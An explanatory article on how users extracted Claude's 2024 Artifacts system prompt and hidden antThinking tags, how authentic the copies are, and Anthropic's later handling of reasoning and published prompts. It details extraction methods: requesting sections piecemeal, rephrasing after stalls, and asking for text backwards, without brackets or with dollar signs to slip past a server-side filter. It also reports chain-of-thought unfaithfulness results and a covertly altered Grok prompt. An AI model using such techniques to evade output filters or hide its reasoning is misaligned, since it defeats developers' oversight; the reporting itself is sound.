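# The extraction of Claude's Artifacts system prompt and its hidden "antThinking" tags, June 2024

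## How users obtained the Artifacts instructions, and how reliable the copies are

Anthropic released its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on 20 June 2024, along with Artifacts, a new feature of its chat website. By the end of the month, users had got the model to repeat the feature's hidden instructions, and they shared copies online. The instructions required the model to reason for a sentence or two inside "antThinking" tags, which the chat never displayed.

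A system prompt is text, normally hidden from users, that a company places before every conversation to tell its model how to behave. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the system prompt in the Claude apps supplies current information, such as the names of Anthropic's latest models, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Prompt extraction means getting a model to repeat its system prompt in its answers. It doesn't require breaking into the company's computers, because the text is already in the model's input.

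Artifacts is a feature of Claude.ai that shows code, documents and web pages in a panel beside the chat. Anthropic introduced it as a preview in its launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The software developer Simon Willison tried it on the day of the announcement. In a piece also titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, he describes asking for a web app that teaches about Mandelbrot fractals and getting one that ran inside the chat page.

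The panel exists only in Anthropic's own app, so the app carried instructions that the developer API did not. Programmers use the API to send text to the model from their own software, which has no such panel. The Chinese-language blogger hwb96 came across this difference by accident, as described in *Claude Artifacts原理探究* (roughly, "how Claude Artifacts works"). When hwb96 asked the June 2024 model for a diagram through the API, the request came to a few dozen tokens (word fragments used to measure text length), and no wording produced an artifact. The same request through LobeChat, a chat application from another developer, came to more than 4,000 tokens and did produce one. LobeChat was adding its own long system prompt, which turned out to be an edited copy of the extracted Claude text.

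Anthropic had not been especially secretive about its system prompts. In March 2024 Amanda Askell, a researcher at the company, went through the Claude 3 system prompt in a public Twitter thread. In *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, Willison (2024) was pleased to see a company "proudly documenting" its prompt. That prompt was short and dealt with general conduct, such as how to handle controversial topics. Three months later Anthropic launched Artifacts with a much longer set of instructions, which the launch announcement did not mention.

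### The June 2024 copies

The earliest dated trace is a post on X by @elder_plinius, known as "Pliny the Liberator". The Decoder's *Claude 4 can apparently follow a 60,000-character system prompt* reports that Pliny later leaked the Claude 4 prompt as well. hwb96 lists the post's URL among the references. Post IDs on X encode the time of posting, and this one gives 07:24 UTC on 21 June, shortly after midnight in California and less than a day after the launch. The ID does not show what the post contained.

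Two days later, on 23 June, an X user named Alex Northstar shared a copy of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt "courtesy of @elder_plinius". The newsletter issue *LEAKED system prompt of the BEST AI currently on the market*, from The 4-Hour AI Workweek, reprints it in full. The prompt's second sentence gives the current date as Thursday, June 20, 2024. The app fills in that date when a conversation starts, so if the line is genuine, someone extracted the text from Claude on launch day. Another newsletter issue, Solan Sync's *This is what $300,000 in Anthropic prompt engineering yields*, opens with the same text and date, and is more likely a reprint than a second extraction.

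Northstar's copy has no Artifacts section. It holds only the general instructions, which cover Claude's identity, its knowledge cutoff, how to treat faces in images, and which filler phrases to avoid. The feature may have been off when the prompt was extracted. Willison (2024) notes in *How Anthropic built Artifacts* that users had to switch it on themselves until late August 2024, and someone who had not done so would presumably have had no Artifacts instructions to extract. Alternatively, Pliny may have had both parts and Northstar passed on only one.

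*2024 Claude-3.5-sonnet-prompt* (2024), a document from LifeArchitect.ai, a website about AI models, contains only the Artifacts section, about 2,800 words. It is dated June 2024, with no day given. Two of X's shortened links appear in the middle of the text, and the colour code "#8884d8", part of a sample chart, has become a link to an X hashtag, which suggests that someone had posted the section on X by the end of June. The document does not name the poster, though Pliny is the obvious candidate.

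Reddit's role is less clear and may have come later. hwb96 links to two threads, one in a ChatGPT forum about Claude having a "moral crisis" as a jailbreak leaks something, and one in a Claude forum titled "antthinking", but dates neither. The first person to extract the text is unknown. Pliny has the earliest dated post and is the only person credited at the time, though for the general instructions. Anyone with an account could have tried on launch day, since people got the text by asking for it in ordinary chat messages, often a section at a time, and rewording the request when Claude stopped.

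### What people made of it

Northstar told his readers on X to "Study it." The newsletter called the prompt a masterclass and credited it to a prompt engineer whom Anthropic had supposedly hired for $300,000, with no evidence that this person wrote any of it. *The Claude Sonnet 3.5 System Prompt Leak*, an undated analysis, took the Artifacts text as formal proof of a "structured and rational thought process" and guessed that a search system was behind it, though nothing in the prompt describes one. Isekai Dev Guide's *Learn how to Prompt from The Claude Sonnet 3.5 Leaked System Prompt* (2024) used the text as teaching material while admitting that nobody could be sure it was real, though that hardly matters for a lesson in prompt writing.

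LobeChat's developers used the text in their application and renamed the tags; antThinking, for example, became "lobeThinking". The application also showed users the reasoning that Anthropic's website left out. In hwb96's view, this gives people the impression that the model really is thinking.

Users were also suspicious, mostly about what else might be hidden. A developer who blogs as njpearman extracted the prompt himself in the late summer of 2024 and found that Claude's output kept breaking off at the same sentence. In *Claude can't tell you what it's thinking*, njpearman (2024) recalls going "full paranoia" and imagining that Anthropic had built a guard to protect the prompt, but he later concluded that there was no such protection. The breaks had a simpler cause, and they are some of the best evidence that the text is genuine.

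### Could Claude have made it up?

A language model asked for its instructions can produce text that only looks like them, and this seems to have happened on Reddit. hwb96 repeats a Reddit user's list of further hidden tags, with names like "ogetacileP" and "oneeroNtsuJ". One was supposedly for weighing the ethics of a request and another for declining politely. None of these tags appears in any copy of the prompt. Their names look like words garbled while being spelt backwards, and Claude most likely invented them for someone who kept asking for more.

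The general instructions can be checked against the version Anthropic published in late August 2024, dated 12 July. Willison's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) quotes four passages from the official text, on controversial topics, step-by-step reasoning, faces and filler words, and all four match Northstar's June copy word for word. PromptHub's *Anthropic* (2024) reproduces the whole official text, which contains a grammatical slip also found in the June copy. A forger would have been very unlikely to invent the same slip: if a user asks for more detail about the Claude 3 models, "should encourage the user to check the Anthropic website", with no subject before "should".

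The differences between the June and July texts also suggest that the June copy is genuine. The June copy has a paragraph forbidding help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, which the July text lacks, and the July text adds "role-play" to the list of things Claude is happy to do. Anthropic could easily have made such edits in three weeks, and the differences make it unlikely that somebody pasted the official text into the newsletter afterwards and backdated it.

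This evidence supports only the general instructions. The official July text has no Artifacts section, so the Artifacts instructions, the part of the leak people cared about most, need other evidence.

njpearman pieced the prompt together over many exchanges with Claude. His post, *The Claude Artifacts system prompt (or message)*, reports the same Artifacts section as the June leak, with the same tags and the same rules about when to create an artifact, followed by general sections that seemed to match what Anthropic had published. Claude could not have been reciting the leak from memory, because its training data ended in April 2024, two months before the leak. The main weakness is that njpearman could have seen the June text and steered Claude toward it, although he describes working from one fragment to the next and being puzzled by what he found. He also wrote that he "can't be certain"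 the result was complete, and he found one section only while editing his post.

His version also has a numbered list, after the examples of good artifacts, explaining what each example demonstrates. The June copy has only a one-line description above each example. Anthropic may have added the list over the summer, but it reads very much like a model's summary of material it had trouble reproducing, and njpearman says the website mangled this part. The model may therefore have invented the list, even if most of the copy is accurate.

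The website's behaviour is stronger evidence that Claude did not invent the antThinking tag. According to the extracted text, Claude writes this tag before each artifact. Users never saw one, so if the text is accurate, Anthropic's software must have removed it. Claude should then have trouble repeating any sentence that contains the tag, and njpearman found that it did. In two separate places, the output stopped at the word before the tag, hung, and ended in a network error. A name that Claude had made up would not have had this effect. He also looked through the data that Anthropic's servers sent to his browser and found no antThinking tags, which suggests that they were removed on the server.

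*Reverse Engineering Claude Artifacts*, by the engineer Ghodrati, reports that in June 2024 a developer named Reid Barber found related tags, called antArtifact, in Claude's output, which the web page used to open the side panel. The extracted instructions call for the same tags around every artifact. Barber was studying how the feature worked, so his finding does not depend on Claude's account of its own instructions.

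### "Briefly" or "immediately"

The copies differ only in small ways. Here are the June document and the November 2024 copy in Isekai Dev Guide, side by side.

| Passage | *2024 Claude-3.5-sonnet-prompt* | Isekai Dev Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the first rule | "Briefly before invoking an artifact" | "Immediately before invoking an artifact" |
| Icon library | lucid3-react | lucide-react |
| Loop in a Python example | while true | while True |
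| List in a JavaScript example | array(12) | Array(12) |
| Spelling of the tag | antthinking | antThinking |
| Name of the factorial artifact | "factorial-calculator" in the reasoning, "factorial-script" in the tag | the same mismatch |

The most likely explanation for the first row is that Anthropic revised the wording. Both words make sense, they look nothing alike, and "immediately" is the better instruction, so an editor had a reason to change it. njpearman's own extraction also has "Immediately", which puts the change between late June and early September. The possibility that Claude swapped the words in a single extraction can't be ruled out entirely. That is less plausible when two later copies agree, but Isekai Dev Guide took its text from other people, so its copy may come from the same extraction as someone else's.

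"Lucid3-react" looks like an error introduced in copying. The real library is lucide-react, and if the original prompt had used the wrong name, any component that used the library's icons would have broken. The wrong name occurs twice, so a typo is unlikely. Replacing "e" with "3" is an old internet spelling habit, so a person rather than a model may have made the change, though this is a guess. The missing capitals also look like copying errors, since neither "while true" nor "array(12)" would run.

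Other damage probably came from copying the text from a web page. The November text numbers its rules from one to seven, while the June text keeps only the first number. In one June example, the word "python" stands alone above a piece of code, where a chat page would display the language's name. Both errors are common in formatted text pasted from a browser.

The mismatch in the last row of the table is more useful than any of the differences. In the worked examples in both copies, the sample reasoning refers to an artifact named "factorial-calculator", but the tag directly below it names the artifact "factorial-script". The mismatch probably comes from whoever at Anthropic wrote the examples, because two people would hardly introduce the same inconsistency separately. The November copy could also descend from the June one, with somebody fixing the obvious errors along the way, in which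 case the two count as one piece of evidence.

The copy at the end of hwb96's article certainly comes from the same source as the LifeArchitect document. It has the same "Briefly", "lucid3-react" and missing capitals, and it breaks off in the middle of the same sentence about binary search, leaving a blank line before "in context". Because the two share a source, their agreement doesn't help confirm the text. The copies are good evidence of what Anthropic told Claude to do, but when quoting exact wording or the capitalization of a tag, it is safer to say which copy is being quoted.

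## What the instructions said and what the antThinking tags did

Most of the Artifacts instructions in the June copy, *2024 Claude-3.5-sonnet-prompt*, are for deciding whether a piece of content should go in the side panel or stay in the chat.

### The rules for making an artifact

The text begins with two lists. The first describes a good artifact as substantial content, which Anthropic defined as more than 15 lines, that makes sense to someone who hasn't read the conversation and that the user will probably want to edit, reuse or take elsewhere, such as a report or a presentation. The second covers what to keep out of the panel, including short snippets, explanations, comments on an existing artifact and replies to what look like one-off questions.

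The usage notes that follow also discourage artifacts. Claude should make no more than one per message unless the user asks for more, and should put content in the chat itself where possible, because needless artifacts "can be jarring for users". If someone asks for an image, Claude can offer to draw it in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. Anthropic suggests some self-deprecating humor, since Claude isn't very good at this.

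Before making an artifact, Claude must write one sentence inside antThinking tags, assessing the content against the two lists and considering whether it "would work just fine without an artifact". If the content passes, Claude decides in another sentence whether this is a new artifact or an update to an existing one. Anthropic expected updates to be more common.

Claude then puts the content inside antArtifact tags. The opening tag has an identifier, a title and a type. The identifier is a short hyphenated name, which Claude has to reuse when it updates an artifact, presumably so that the software changes the right one. The type determines how the panel displays the content. The six types are code, text documents, web pages, SVG images, Mermaid diagrams (charts written as text) and React components (interactive pieces of a web page).

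Much of the text covers technical limits on the artifact types. For example, web pages can load outside scripts from only one site, and React components can use only a few named libraries. Claude must also write out the whole artifact every time, rather than replace unchanged code with a comment. njpearman found that Claude often broke this rule, especially in long chats. Under the instructions, Claude should not make an artifact when in doubt.

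### Two of the examples

Eight worked examples follow the rules. Six of them end in an artifact and two don't.

In the first example, a user asks for a Python script to calculate the factorial of a number (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number). Claude's reply starts with a visible line announcing the script. In the antThinking passage that follows, Claude judges that the script is self-contained and likely to be reused or modified, notes that the new conversation has no earlier artifacts, and decides to create one. It then writes the opening antArtifact tag, with the identifier "factorial-script", the code type and the title "Simple Python factorial script", followed by the program. The user would see the opening line and a panel containing the script, but not the antThinking passage.

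In the last example, Claude decides not to create an artifact. A user learning algorithms asks how binary search works and asks for a simple version in Python. (Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search.) Claude again starts with visible text, a short explanation and a promise to walk through the code. In the hidden passage, it reasons that "the code is part of the explanation, not a standalone tool", and that a separate panel would interrupt the lesson. It then puts the code in the chat, without an antArtifact tag.

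The different outcomes depend on how the person is likely to use the code, not on its length. As printed, the factorial function has five lines and the binary search function has at least eight. Another example puts a three-line drawing of a blue circle in the panel despite the 15-line criterion. The hidden reasoning for each of the two functions is four sentences long, although the rule is one or two.

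Writing down a judgement can affect Claude's answer even if nobody reads it, because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Once Claude has written that something would make a poor artifact, it is much less likely to go on and make one. The written judgement is a very short example of chain of thought, the usual name for intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

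### How the tags stayed out of sight

Claude produced its reply as a single stream of text containing the visible sentences, the hidden judgement and the artifact. Software then removed the antThinking tags before the reply reached the user's browser, but left the antArtifact tags, which the web page turned into a link and a panel.

njpearman, whose replies stalled wherever Claude tried to write the tag, found several ways past the problem. When he asked Claude to skip the first rule and start from the second, the text came through normally. When he asked for the missing sentence backwards, Claude produced it, and he could read off the name of the tag. He then asked for the sentence with the angle brackets around the name removed, and got it without any trouble.

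From this he inferred that a program on Anthropic's servers detected the opening tag, withheld everything after it until the closing tag arrived, and then acted on Claude's decision. There is good evidence that text was withheld. When Claude quotes the first rule, it writes an opening tag in the middle of a sentence and never closes it, so a filter of this kind would withhold the rest of the reply until the connection timed out. hwb96 also reports that another user told Claude to write dollar signs instead of angle brackets and then saw the reasoning in the chat, as would happen if the filter matched only the exact tag. Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the software, so the server-side filter is still an inference, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all of this evidence.

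There is much less evidence that the software acted on the verdict. njpearman couldn't work out what happened after a negative judgement, so he tried to cause one. He asked Claude for a sample passage calling something a bad artifact idea, and Claude declined. He then rewrote the rules so that Claude would consider every artifact worthless. Claude still made artifacts, but their content was gloomy, including a web page with the heading "This Page is a Waste of Internet". His copy of the prompt had only two examples, both about factorials. The June copy has two negative examples that his lacks. In them, Claude writes that an artifact would be a bad idea and continues in the chat, which suggests that the software only has to delete the passage, whatever the verdict.

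The filter acted on only one string of characters, as a display filter would. An effective guard against prompt extraction would also have covered the rest of the prompt, and would have blocked the same sentence when the brackets were removed. He understandably suspected such a guard at first, because a reply that stops in the middle of a secret-looking sentence looks the same to the user whether the software is protecting the prompt or tidying the display.

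Asking for text backwards may also explain the garbled names on the Reddit list of further secret tags. hwb96's version of the list gives eight names forwards and supposedly backwards, but only one of the eight pairs is a true reversal, so the list may include Claude's spelling mistakes. If these tags were real, they would mean that Claude was silently deliberating about its users, but they remain unconfirmed.

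### Hidden reasoning or a layout decision?

Only one tag existed, and people disagree about whether Anthropic used it to hide the model's reasoning from users or only a formatting decision that didn't affect the substance of the answer.

The charge of concealment is correct as a description of what happened. Claude wrote some reasoning, Anthropic's software removed it, and the chat gave no sign that anything was missing. At the end of the prompt, Anthropic also told Claude that it "should not mention any of these instructions to the user" unless the matter "is directly relevant to the query". Anyone who asks about the instructions makes them relevant, and Claude did answer people who asked. njpearman reads the rule as a way to keep the details of the prompt out of unrelated conversations, and he points to a very similar line at the end of the general instructions. That seems more likely than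 an attempt at secrecy, since a company trying to keep a secret would hardly exempt everyone who asks about it. In practice, though, the filter undercut the exception, because the answer shown to the user would break off as soon as Claude wrote the tag.

The worked examples are better evidence for the view that the tags were for formatting decisions. In all eight, Claude tells the user what it will provide before the hidden passage begins, so the main decision left is where to put it. The last lines of the prompt also fit this view. Claude should not produce highly hazardous artifacts, but it should be willing to put anything it would write in the chat into an artifact, so the choice of panel was not supposed to change what Claude would help with. The prompt doesn't tell Claude to use the tags to decide whether to refuse a request or what opinion to give.

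The hidden passages could have a small effect beyond layout, so "no bearing on the substance" is a little too strong. In one example, a teacher asks for ideas for beginners' programs, and Claude decides in the hidden passage to treat its answer as an update. It then produces a new version of the earlier factorial script instead of a separate program.

Nothing stopped Claude from planning its answer inside the tags, either. hwb96 reproduces a sample from LobeChat, whose developers had adapted the leaked prompt, for a card giving a new definition of "artificial intelligence". The reasoning in the sample begins with a decision to treat the subject critically and humorously, using metaphor and irony, and the criteria for an artifact come only afterwards. The sample didn't come from Anthropic's website, and it isn't clear whether a model or a developer wrote it, but it shows how tags meant for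 a formatting decision could also be used for decisions about content. A good collection of what Claude wrote in its antThinking tags would show how it used them, but nobody seems to have published one. Judging by the available text, the view that the tags were for formatting decisions is much closer to the truth.

An online commenter later linked the tags to a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training models to generate chains of thought had become a new focus in 2024, hinting that antThinking might have been an early trace of this work. This is speculation. Amodei was describing training that improves results in mathematics and coding, while the tags held a few sentences about a side panel. A model already trained to reason inside the tags would also have had less need for a written rule and eight examples. *2024 Claude-3.5-sonnet-prompt* includes a contrary note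 that the tag was absent from Claude's training data, but it gives no evidence for this either.

The tags are probably gone. About 18 months after the launch, Ghodrati examined the traffic between Claude.ai and his browser and found that artifacts now ran on tools, which are functions the model can call. Claude used one tool to create a file and another to present it, and he saw no special tags in the response. The format antThinking belonged to was no longer in use, though this doesn't directly prove that Claude had stopped writing the tag, because the old filter would have removed it before it reached him.

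### From raw reasoning to summaries

In February 2025, eight months after the extraction, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could work through a hard problem at length before answering. Users could read this reasoning in raw form, whereas the antThinking text had been hidden from them. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives Anthropic's reasons for showing it. Users could check Claude's answers more easily, and researchers could look for contradictions between what a model thinks and what it tells the user, which may be a sign of deception. Anthropic also found the reasoning interesting to watch.

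It also listed disadvantages. The reasoning could sound detached and contain half-formed or wrong ideas, because Anthropic had not applied its usual character training to it. People trying to get around Claude's safeguards might learn from seeing the reasoning. More speculatively, a model that learned during training that its thoughts would be shown might start to hide some of them. Anthropic called the display a research preview and left open whether later models would show their reasoning.

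Anthropic also worried that the displayed reasoning might not be the real reasoning. It tested this by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and, when a model used a hint, checking whether the model acknowledged this in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. The questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed to reason in writing, so they might acknowledge hints more often on harder problems. But the result weakens one complaint about antThinking, because if Anthropic had shown users the hidden sentences, they would have read Claude's stated reasons for choosing the panel, which may not have been the real ones.

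The raw display lasted three months. When the Claude 4 models came out in May 2025, a smaller model began summarizing long reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4* announcement, only about 5% of cases needed this, because most reasoning was short enough to show in full. The announcement added that customers who wanted the raw text could ask the sales team about access. *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (Axios, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to keep reasoning visible to users "while better securing our models".

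The statement doesn't specify the threat. One likely candidate is distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes chains of thought as a prime target. The Forum is an industry body that includes Anthropic, so it has an interest in the argument, but the reasoning is sound, because a record of how a model reached its answer is more useful for training an imitator than the answer alone. This concern would not have applied to antThinking, since a few sentences about whether a script belongs in a panel are of little use to a competitor.

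By late 2026 Anthropic had stopped showing raw reasoning. According to its developer documentation, *Thinking*, developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newest models. They pay for the full reasoning in both cases. Each response also includes the full text in encrypted form, so that developers can send it back to Claude later in the conversation without being able to read it.

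People who use the Claude app see more by default. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, a timer runs while Claude is thinking, and a "Thinking" section above the answer opens to show a summary. Sometimes Anthropic's safety systems flag something in the reasoning, and the summary breaks off with a message that the rest is not available. In 2024, a user who hit the antThinking filter got a network error and had to guess the cause.

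The summaries haven't satisfied everyone. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding tool had saved on his computer. He expected to find reasoning but found only an encrypted string about 600 characters long. He complains that a person who has to account for what an AI agent did can record its actions but not the reasoning behind them. Anthropic does at least tell people that the text is missing, but this objection is still much stronger than any that could be made to antThinking, because the missing text now covers how Claude solved the problem.

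Anthropic has also built something close to the guard that njpearman imagined, but it protects the model's reasoning rather than the system prompt. On several current models, a developer who asks Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may get a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction".

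## What Anthropic has published since, and what it leaves out

On 26 August 2024, two months after the extraction, Anthropic published the system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, all dated 12 July 2024, in its documentation. Alex Albert, the company's head of developer relations, announced the page on X. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* (2024) reprints his post, in which he promised to "log changes we make to the default system prompts" on Claude.ai and the mobile apps. The log would not cover the API, where these prompts have no effect.

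The technology news site VentureBeat reported that AI developers were delighted and wrote that Anthropic had outdone the jailbreakers. It also noted that Anthropic had still not released the models or their training data.

Anthropic kept a log of its system prompts. According to jsynowiec's *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, Anthropic split the Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt in September 2024 into one version for text and another for text with images. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Sonnet 3.5* (2024), the German edition of the official page, includes a further version from 22 November, with the changed passages marked.

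### The missing Artifacts instructions

The August release left out the Artifacts instructions, and the researcher Mohammed Sahli criticized Anthropic for this in a Medium post. Anthropic told VentureBeat, which had asked about the omission, that Artifacts had not been available to all users when the prompts came out. This was true, as general availability began one day later, on 27 August. But anyone could have switched the feature on since June, and the instructions had applied to everyone who did. A spokesperson promised more details "in the coming weeks, including information about Artifacts". Anthropic does not seem to have published an official text of the Artifacts instructions.

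VentureBeat wrote as though the instructions were still unknown, although copies had been online for more than two months. It relayed Sahli's description of Claude working through complex problems systematically and answering concisely. That sounds much more like the general instructions Anthropic had just published than the extracted rules about side panels.

### Did the extraction lead to the release?

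The extraction in June may have prompted Anthropic to publish its own version of the prompt in August. Users had already spread the prompt, so Anthropic had little left to lose by publishing.

Anthropic discussed its prompts in public before Artifacts existed. Askell explained the Claude 3 prompt in March. *11 items tagged "alex-albert"* (Willison, 2024) records that in April Albert quoted a line Anthropic had added to stop Claude from thinking it could open web links. On 18 June, two days before the Artifacts launch, Willison noted that Anthropic had started publishing release notes for its apps and API. Anthropic later published its system prompts in a new section of those notes.

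Anthropic also had a more immediate reason for the release, because users were complaining in August that Claude had got worse. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a popular Reddit post whose author had canceled a subscription because Claude kept forgetting tasks and struggled with basic coding. Albert responded on 26 August, the day of the release, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). He said that Anthropic had not changed the model or the system that runs it, and that he had heard users wanted "more transparency as to when changes, if any, are made". A dated log of prompts gives them that transparency. It also helped Anthropic's case, because a prompt unchanged since 12 July could hardly explain a recent decline.

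However, users could not rule out the Artifacts instructions as a cause by reading the log. Judging by the extracted copies, Anthropic edited those instructions over the summer, changing "briefly" to "immediately". That one-word change is unlikely to have made Claude worse at coding, but users had no official way to check what else had changed.

The omission of Artifacts is evidence against the idea that the leak prompted the publication, because a company responding to the June extraction would probably have published the part that people were passing around. No known statement from Anthropic links the two events, and SiliconANGLE noted that Albert's announcement gave no reason. The leak may have made the decision easier, but the complaints and Anthropic's earlier openness are enough to explain it.

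### Published and extracted text

Anthropic published new system prompts with the Claude 4 models in May 2025. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) praised the company for this and recommended the prompts as an unofficial manual. His "big" disappointment was that they omitted the tool definitions, which describe features such as web search. He took those from a copy that Pliny had extracted, which The Decoder reported was more than 60,000 characters long.

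According to Willison, the official text ended with a ban on flattery and a line about being connected with a person. The nearly identical Claude Opus 4.1 prompt in Anthropic's archive from October 2025 is roughly 10,000 characters long up to that point. By this estimate, Anthropic had published about a sixth of the extracted text.

The rest included 6,471 tokens of search instructions, many of which were rules about what Claude could say. In each answer, it could quote at most one passage from its sources, which had to be under 15 words, and it could not reproduce song lyrics in any form. If a user accused it of infringing copyright, it was never to apologize or admit to infringement. The official prompt contained nothing that would explain why Claude answered such accusations the way it did.

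The tool definitions were still missing from Anthropic's published prompts in April 2026, but they were easy to get. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) asked Claude for an exact copy of every tool description, and Claude listed 23 tools, including ones for weather, sports results and recipes. It also listed "create_file" and "present_files", which fit Ghodrati's finding that artifacts now run on tools.

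Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Soon after, Pliny the Liberator posted a text of about 120,000 characters that he said was its system prompt (*Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked*). Anthropic published the official prompt in English on a Russian documentation page, *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026). The whole page is about 22,000 characters, less than a fifth of the length of Pliny's copy.

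*Mythos system prompt* (gsans, 2026) contains a copy of the extracted text, saved on 11 June, that differs from the official prompt in several places. The official prompt therefore isn't simply the first fifth of the extracted text.

| Subject | Official text | Extracted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Anthropic's products | Claude says it doesn't know and points to the support site | Claude searches Anthropic's documentation first |
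| Recent news | Claude gives what it has and suggests web search | Claude searches without asking permission |
| Child safety | A long block of strict rules | No such block among the rules on refusals |
| Advertising | Nothing | Claude should say that "Claude products", not "Claude", are free of ads |
| Artifacts | One mention, in a list of features | Instructions for artifacts that store data between sessions |

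Without the child-safety block of nearly 3,000 characters, the text common to both is again about a sixth of the extracted copy. The block may be missing because chats with web search didn't have it or had it somewhere else, or because Claude skipped it when repeating its instructions.

The general sections of the longer copy match the official text almost word for word, but this is weaker evidence that the copy is genuine than the similar match was in 2024. Northstar's copy was online two months before Anthropic published anything to compare it with, whereas the official Fable 5 prompt is dated 9 June, two days before gsans saved the longer copy, so a forger could have started from the official text and made up the rest. The differences between the two texts are better evidence, because most of them are what one would expect in a version written for chats with web search, and Anthropic confirmed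 five months later that such versions exist.

The fractions are also rough because Anthropic assembles the prompt to suit each chat. The extracted Fable 5 text, for example, includes a note that the user has not turned on Claude's memory feature. With fewer features on, the prompt would presumably be shorter, and the official text would make up a larger share of it.

### What Anthropic publishes now

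Anthropic used to keep all the official prompts on one long page. By 2 September 2026 it had replaced this with an index and a separate page for each model, according to *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026). Older versions remain available. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, has the original prompt from October 2025 and a revision from January 2026. Every page also comes as plain text, so Willison could build a public archive that shows what changed between versions. Anthropic still updates the log, and its official prompt for Claude Opus 5 already mentions Fable 5.2.

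Someone who reads only the log can misunderstand two changes between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The first is a long new section that forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books. Willison connects it to news, days earlier, that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. He may be right about the timing, but the search instructions in the extracted Claude 4 prompt had banned song lyrics more than a year before. The new section puts a ban in the core system prompt, which also applies when search is off.

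The second change was a removal. The Fable 5 prompt had told Claude that it could end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, and the Fable 5.1 prompt dropped this. Claude may still have the option, though comparing the two prompts suggests otherwise. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, Claude described detailed rules for ending a chat and said they came from a separate block of instructions that Anthropic adds for particular features. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, as the list of invented tags on Reddit showed, but this answer is plausible because the extracted Fable 5 copy has separate blocks for memory and for storing data in artifacts.

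In late October 2026, Anthropic's index page didn't indicate that chats might run on different versions of the prompt. By 29 November, Anthropic had added that the log gives only one version of each current model's core prompt, which some chats use when web search is off. All other chats, including every chat with web search on, use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. The unpublished text therefore includes core instructions that can differ from the published ones, as well as tool definitions. Anthropic doesn't say how many chats use the published version or how much the others differ from it. In the Fable 5 copy, most of the differences in the core sections are harmless adjustments for search, but this is only one copy of one model's prompt.

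### Claude Code and Cowork

The log doesn't cover Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool) or Cowork (its desktop app for office work). Willison regretted both omissions in September 2026. Outsiders have partly made up for the lack of Claude Code prompts. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, a public catalogue, grew from 350 entries to 515 in June 2026. The number of entries gives an idea of how many separate pieces of text steer the product.

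Anthropic sometimes discusses its system prompts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, the company made the cut because its newest models do better with fewer instructions. Tariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, said that examples tend to hold these models back. The 2024 Artifacts prompt, by contrast, had eight worked examples. But the change became known through an employee's remarks, and there are no official before and after versions to compare.

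Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on 16 April 2026 the company added an instruction to the Claude Code prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Anthropic then ran wider tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

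Users had been complaining since early March, so the line can't have been the whole explanation. Anthropic also blamed a lower default setting for how much Claude reasons and a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning. A public log like the one Albert had offered users of the chat apps in 2024 would have shown the new length limits on the day they took effect, though it would not have revealed the bug. Anthropic promised broader testing of every change to the Claude Code prompt and better tools for reviewing changes internally, but not a public log.

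## The arguments for and against public system prompts

Much of the argument over public system prompts concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which began publishing the prompts of its chatbot Grok after a scandal.

### Accountability

In May 2025 Grok started answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI apologized and blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without authorization. It had also blamed an employee in February, after somebody told Grok not to mention Musk's role in spreading misinformation. This time xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised to keep them up to date.

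The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, wrote *Make The Prompt Public* just after the episode. The group urges other companies to publish their system prompts too, and governments to consider requiring it. It argues that the prompt is the easiest place to bias a model. An edit to the prompt takes effect at once, while training often takes weeks or months, so someone who wants to bias the model's answers quickly will edit the prompt. If the prompt is public, everyone can see the edit.

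Grok generated replies telling users that its instructions were to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to mention this even when answering unrelated questions. The AI Futures Project admits that Grok may have hallucinated this text. It also mentions a suggestion that the command reached Grok through a separate tool, in which case publishing the system prompt would not have exposed it.

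The group is more worried about subtler interference, such as a chatbot that gradually steers people toward its owner's politics, or one that recommends an advertiser's drug to someone who feels sad. It also fears that a few people could eventually gain enormous power by writing secret instructions for superhuman AI.

One objection is that a company could publish one prompt and use another. The group answers that companies could also lie about car emissions or the calories in cookies, but mostly don't, because regulators, investors and journalists punish outright lies. The group also proposes legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers.

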